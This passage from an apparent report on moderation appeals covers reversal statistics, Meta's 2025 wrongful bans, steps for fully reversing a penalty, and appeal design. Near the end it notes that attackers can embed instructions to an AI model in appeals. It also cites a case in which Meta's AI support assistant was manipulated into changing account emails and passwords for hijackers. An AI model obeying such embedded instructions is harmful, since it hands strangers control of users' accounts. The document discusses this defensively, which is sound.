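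When Appeals Centre Europe did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time, including in complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up. The centre overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 35 percent of the account suspensions. The suspension figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 requests to review a suspension were eligible.

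The share of appeals a company approves depends partly on how it counts them. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports that it approved 42 percent of users' appeals. If it left out duplicates, the figure would be 47 percent.

### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

Most people never appeal, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose two operators each impose 10,000 penalties. Both review appeals equally well, reversing 80 percent of the wrong penalties that users appeal and 5 percent of the right ones. The first operator's appeal form is easy to find, but the second hides its form several pages deep.

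| | Easy to appeal | Hard to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong penalties | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against wrong penalties | 200 | 90 |
| Appeals against right penalties | 180 | 140 |
| Reversals | 169 | 79 |
| Reversal rate | 44% | 34% |
| True error rate | 10% | 30% |

The second operator makes three times as many mistakes but has the lower reversal rate. An operator that aims to lower its reversal rate can do so by discouraging valid appeals.

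Unfounded appeals also lower the success rate. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube in six months for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which may partly explain YouTube's low rate. The subject of an appeal also affects its chances. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites an investigation by HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid's internal complaints succeeded in 24 percent of cases in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025, far below the platforms' overall averages.

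Dividing reversals by total penalties gives a rough minimum for the error rate, provided that reviewers seldom clear real offenders. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026, which gives a minimum of about 0.4 percent, though the true rate could be far higher.

Large numbers of penalties also don't imply large numbers of potential appeals. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) lists 43.7 million account terminations in the EU in six months, 92 percent of them automated. Many of these accounts were probably fakes whose owners opened new ones instead of appealing. But even a small error rate would affect many real people. If 1 percent of the terminations were wrong, that would be 437,000 accounts.

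### Meta's wrongful suspensions in 2025

For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly suspended their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition. Meta acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem.

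Nobody knows how many suspensions were wrongful, because complaints and signatures don't prove that each ban was wrong. But Meta often reversed bans after the BBC asked about them. A Dutch shop owner who had lost her account in April got it back the week the BBC sent its questions. Five minutes later, Meta suspended her personal account again.

A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator confirmed the ban in June. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised. Hours after the BBC contacted Meta about his experience, the company banned him from Instagram again, and from Facebook for the first time. It lifted the Facebook ban two days later.

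Meta also widened its child safety rules that summer. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that from July, Meta could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. That change can't explain bans from April or May, though it may have contributed to later ones.

The complaints continued into 2026. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a disabled account, drew more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material or rejected their appeals within moments. In October, Ströbele Romero reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (2026) that Meta was still suspending accounts without clear reasons, including the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings.

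The Oversight Board upheld the ban in the case it reviewed because the account's owner had posted threats of violence against a journalist. Meta had overlooked those threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew. So a victim of real abuse needed personal contacts to get Meta to act, much as wrongly banned users needed a broadcaster's help.

### Reversing a penalty completely

Giving back access doesn't undo everything that a wrong penalty has caused. A full reversal has five steps.

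1. **Restore access.** The operator returns the account to its previous level in every product that the penalty affected. It also records the verdict on the conduct, so that the detector can't penalise the same conduct again. OpenAI can't yet manage even this step for identifiers that its biology safeguards have blocked.

2. **Remove the penalty.** The operator recalculates the score from the log as if the wrong flag had never happened. Suppose each flag adds 100 penalty points with a half-life of four weeks. A wrong flag from eight weeks ago now accounts for 25 points, and a second flag from four weeks ago accounts for 50. Subtracting the original 100 points from the total of 75 would leave the account with an undeserved credit. Subtracting 25 leaves 50, which is correct only if the second flag was justified. If it came from the user's retries after the first restriction, the total should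 be zero. The operator should therefore recheck every flag that followed the wrong one.

3. **Correct the training label.** The operator marks the event as honest wherever it has stored a copy, including in data it has already prepared for the next detector. The current detector will keep making the mistake until the operator retrains it, so similar conduct may need a temporary exception. Successful appeals shouldn't be the only source of corrected labels, because they would teach the detector mostly about people who know how to appeal.

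4. **Undo penalties on linked accounts.** If a tool in Ericsson's system wrongly loses 18 points, each tool that directly depends on it loses 9, and the operator has to return those too. It should restore linked accounts without making each owner appeal, unless they broke a rule themselves. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta disabled several accounts belonging to the same user, and two of them had also targeted the journalist. Even if Meta had been wrong about the main account, it would have had to judge those two on their own posts.

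5. **Adjust the accuser's score.** If a report led to the penalty, the system probably counted that report as true. Take a reporter with six true reports and one false one under EscRepVote, the mechanism that makes each false report cost more than the last. The reporter's score is 0.67. If the appeal proves the latest report false, the record becomes five true and two false, and the score falls to 0.41. If the appeal leaves the facts unsettled, the operator should only remove the credit, which gives 0.64.

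TikTok carried out part of this process for a user in Romania whose account it had suspended for hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe found that the post broke no rule and recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok reported that it had done so.

### How attackers can use appeals

Offenders can appeal too. If each new appeal gets an independent review, persistent offenders will eventually find a reviewer who clears them by mistake. The operator should therefore allow one appeal per penalty and reopen the case only for new evidence.

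Appeals can also teach attackers how to avoid the detector. An explanation should identify the rule and the conduct, because an honest user needs both to reply, but it needn't reveal the score or the features that triggered the flag. As with reports, an AI model that handles appeals should assess the logged conduct before it reads the user's argument, because an attacker can include instructions to the model in the appeal.

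The greatest danger is an appeal or support channel that lets an attacker take over an account. Krebs on Security (2026) described how attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to add their own email address to someone else's account and reset the password. They briefly defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* reports that 20,225 accounts were affected. Whoever decides an appeal, human or AI, should be able to lift a penalty but not change the account's email address or password.

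### Who should decide

The Oversight Board argues that an appeal isn't effective if it sends the decision back through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and platforms to prioritise human review for borderline cases. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell adds that users should keep access to their violation record and appeal options even after a platform disables their account.

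A different AI model can decide appeals against small penalties if the operator tests it on cases with known answers. A person should review a permanent ban before it becomes final. If a wrongful ban costs the user $2,000 and a review costs $10, the review is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of correcting a mistake. Ryan's case shows that a human reviewer can repeat the error, so the second reviewer shouldn't see the trust score or the first verdict until they have reached their own verdict.

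Outside bodies are more independent but slower, and they depend on the platform's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, its decisions aren't binding, and platforms rarely sent it the material it needed to review a suspension. It also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material. Many of the people Meta suspended in 2025 most wanted to clear themselves of that accusation, so an independent second review inside the company is more important for them.
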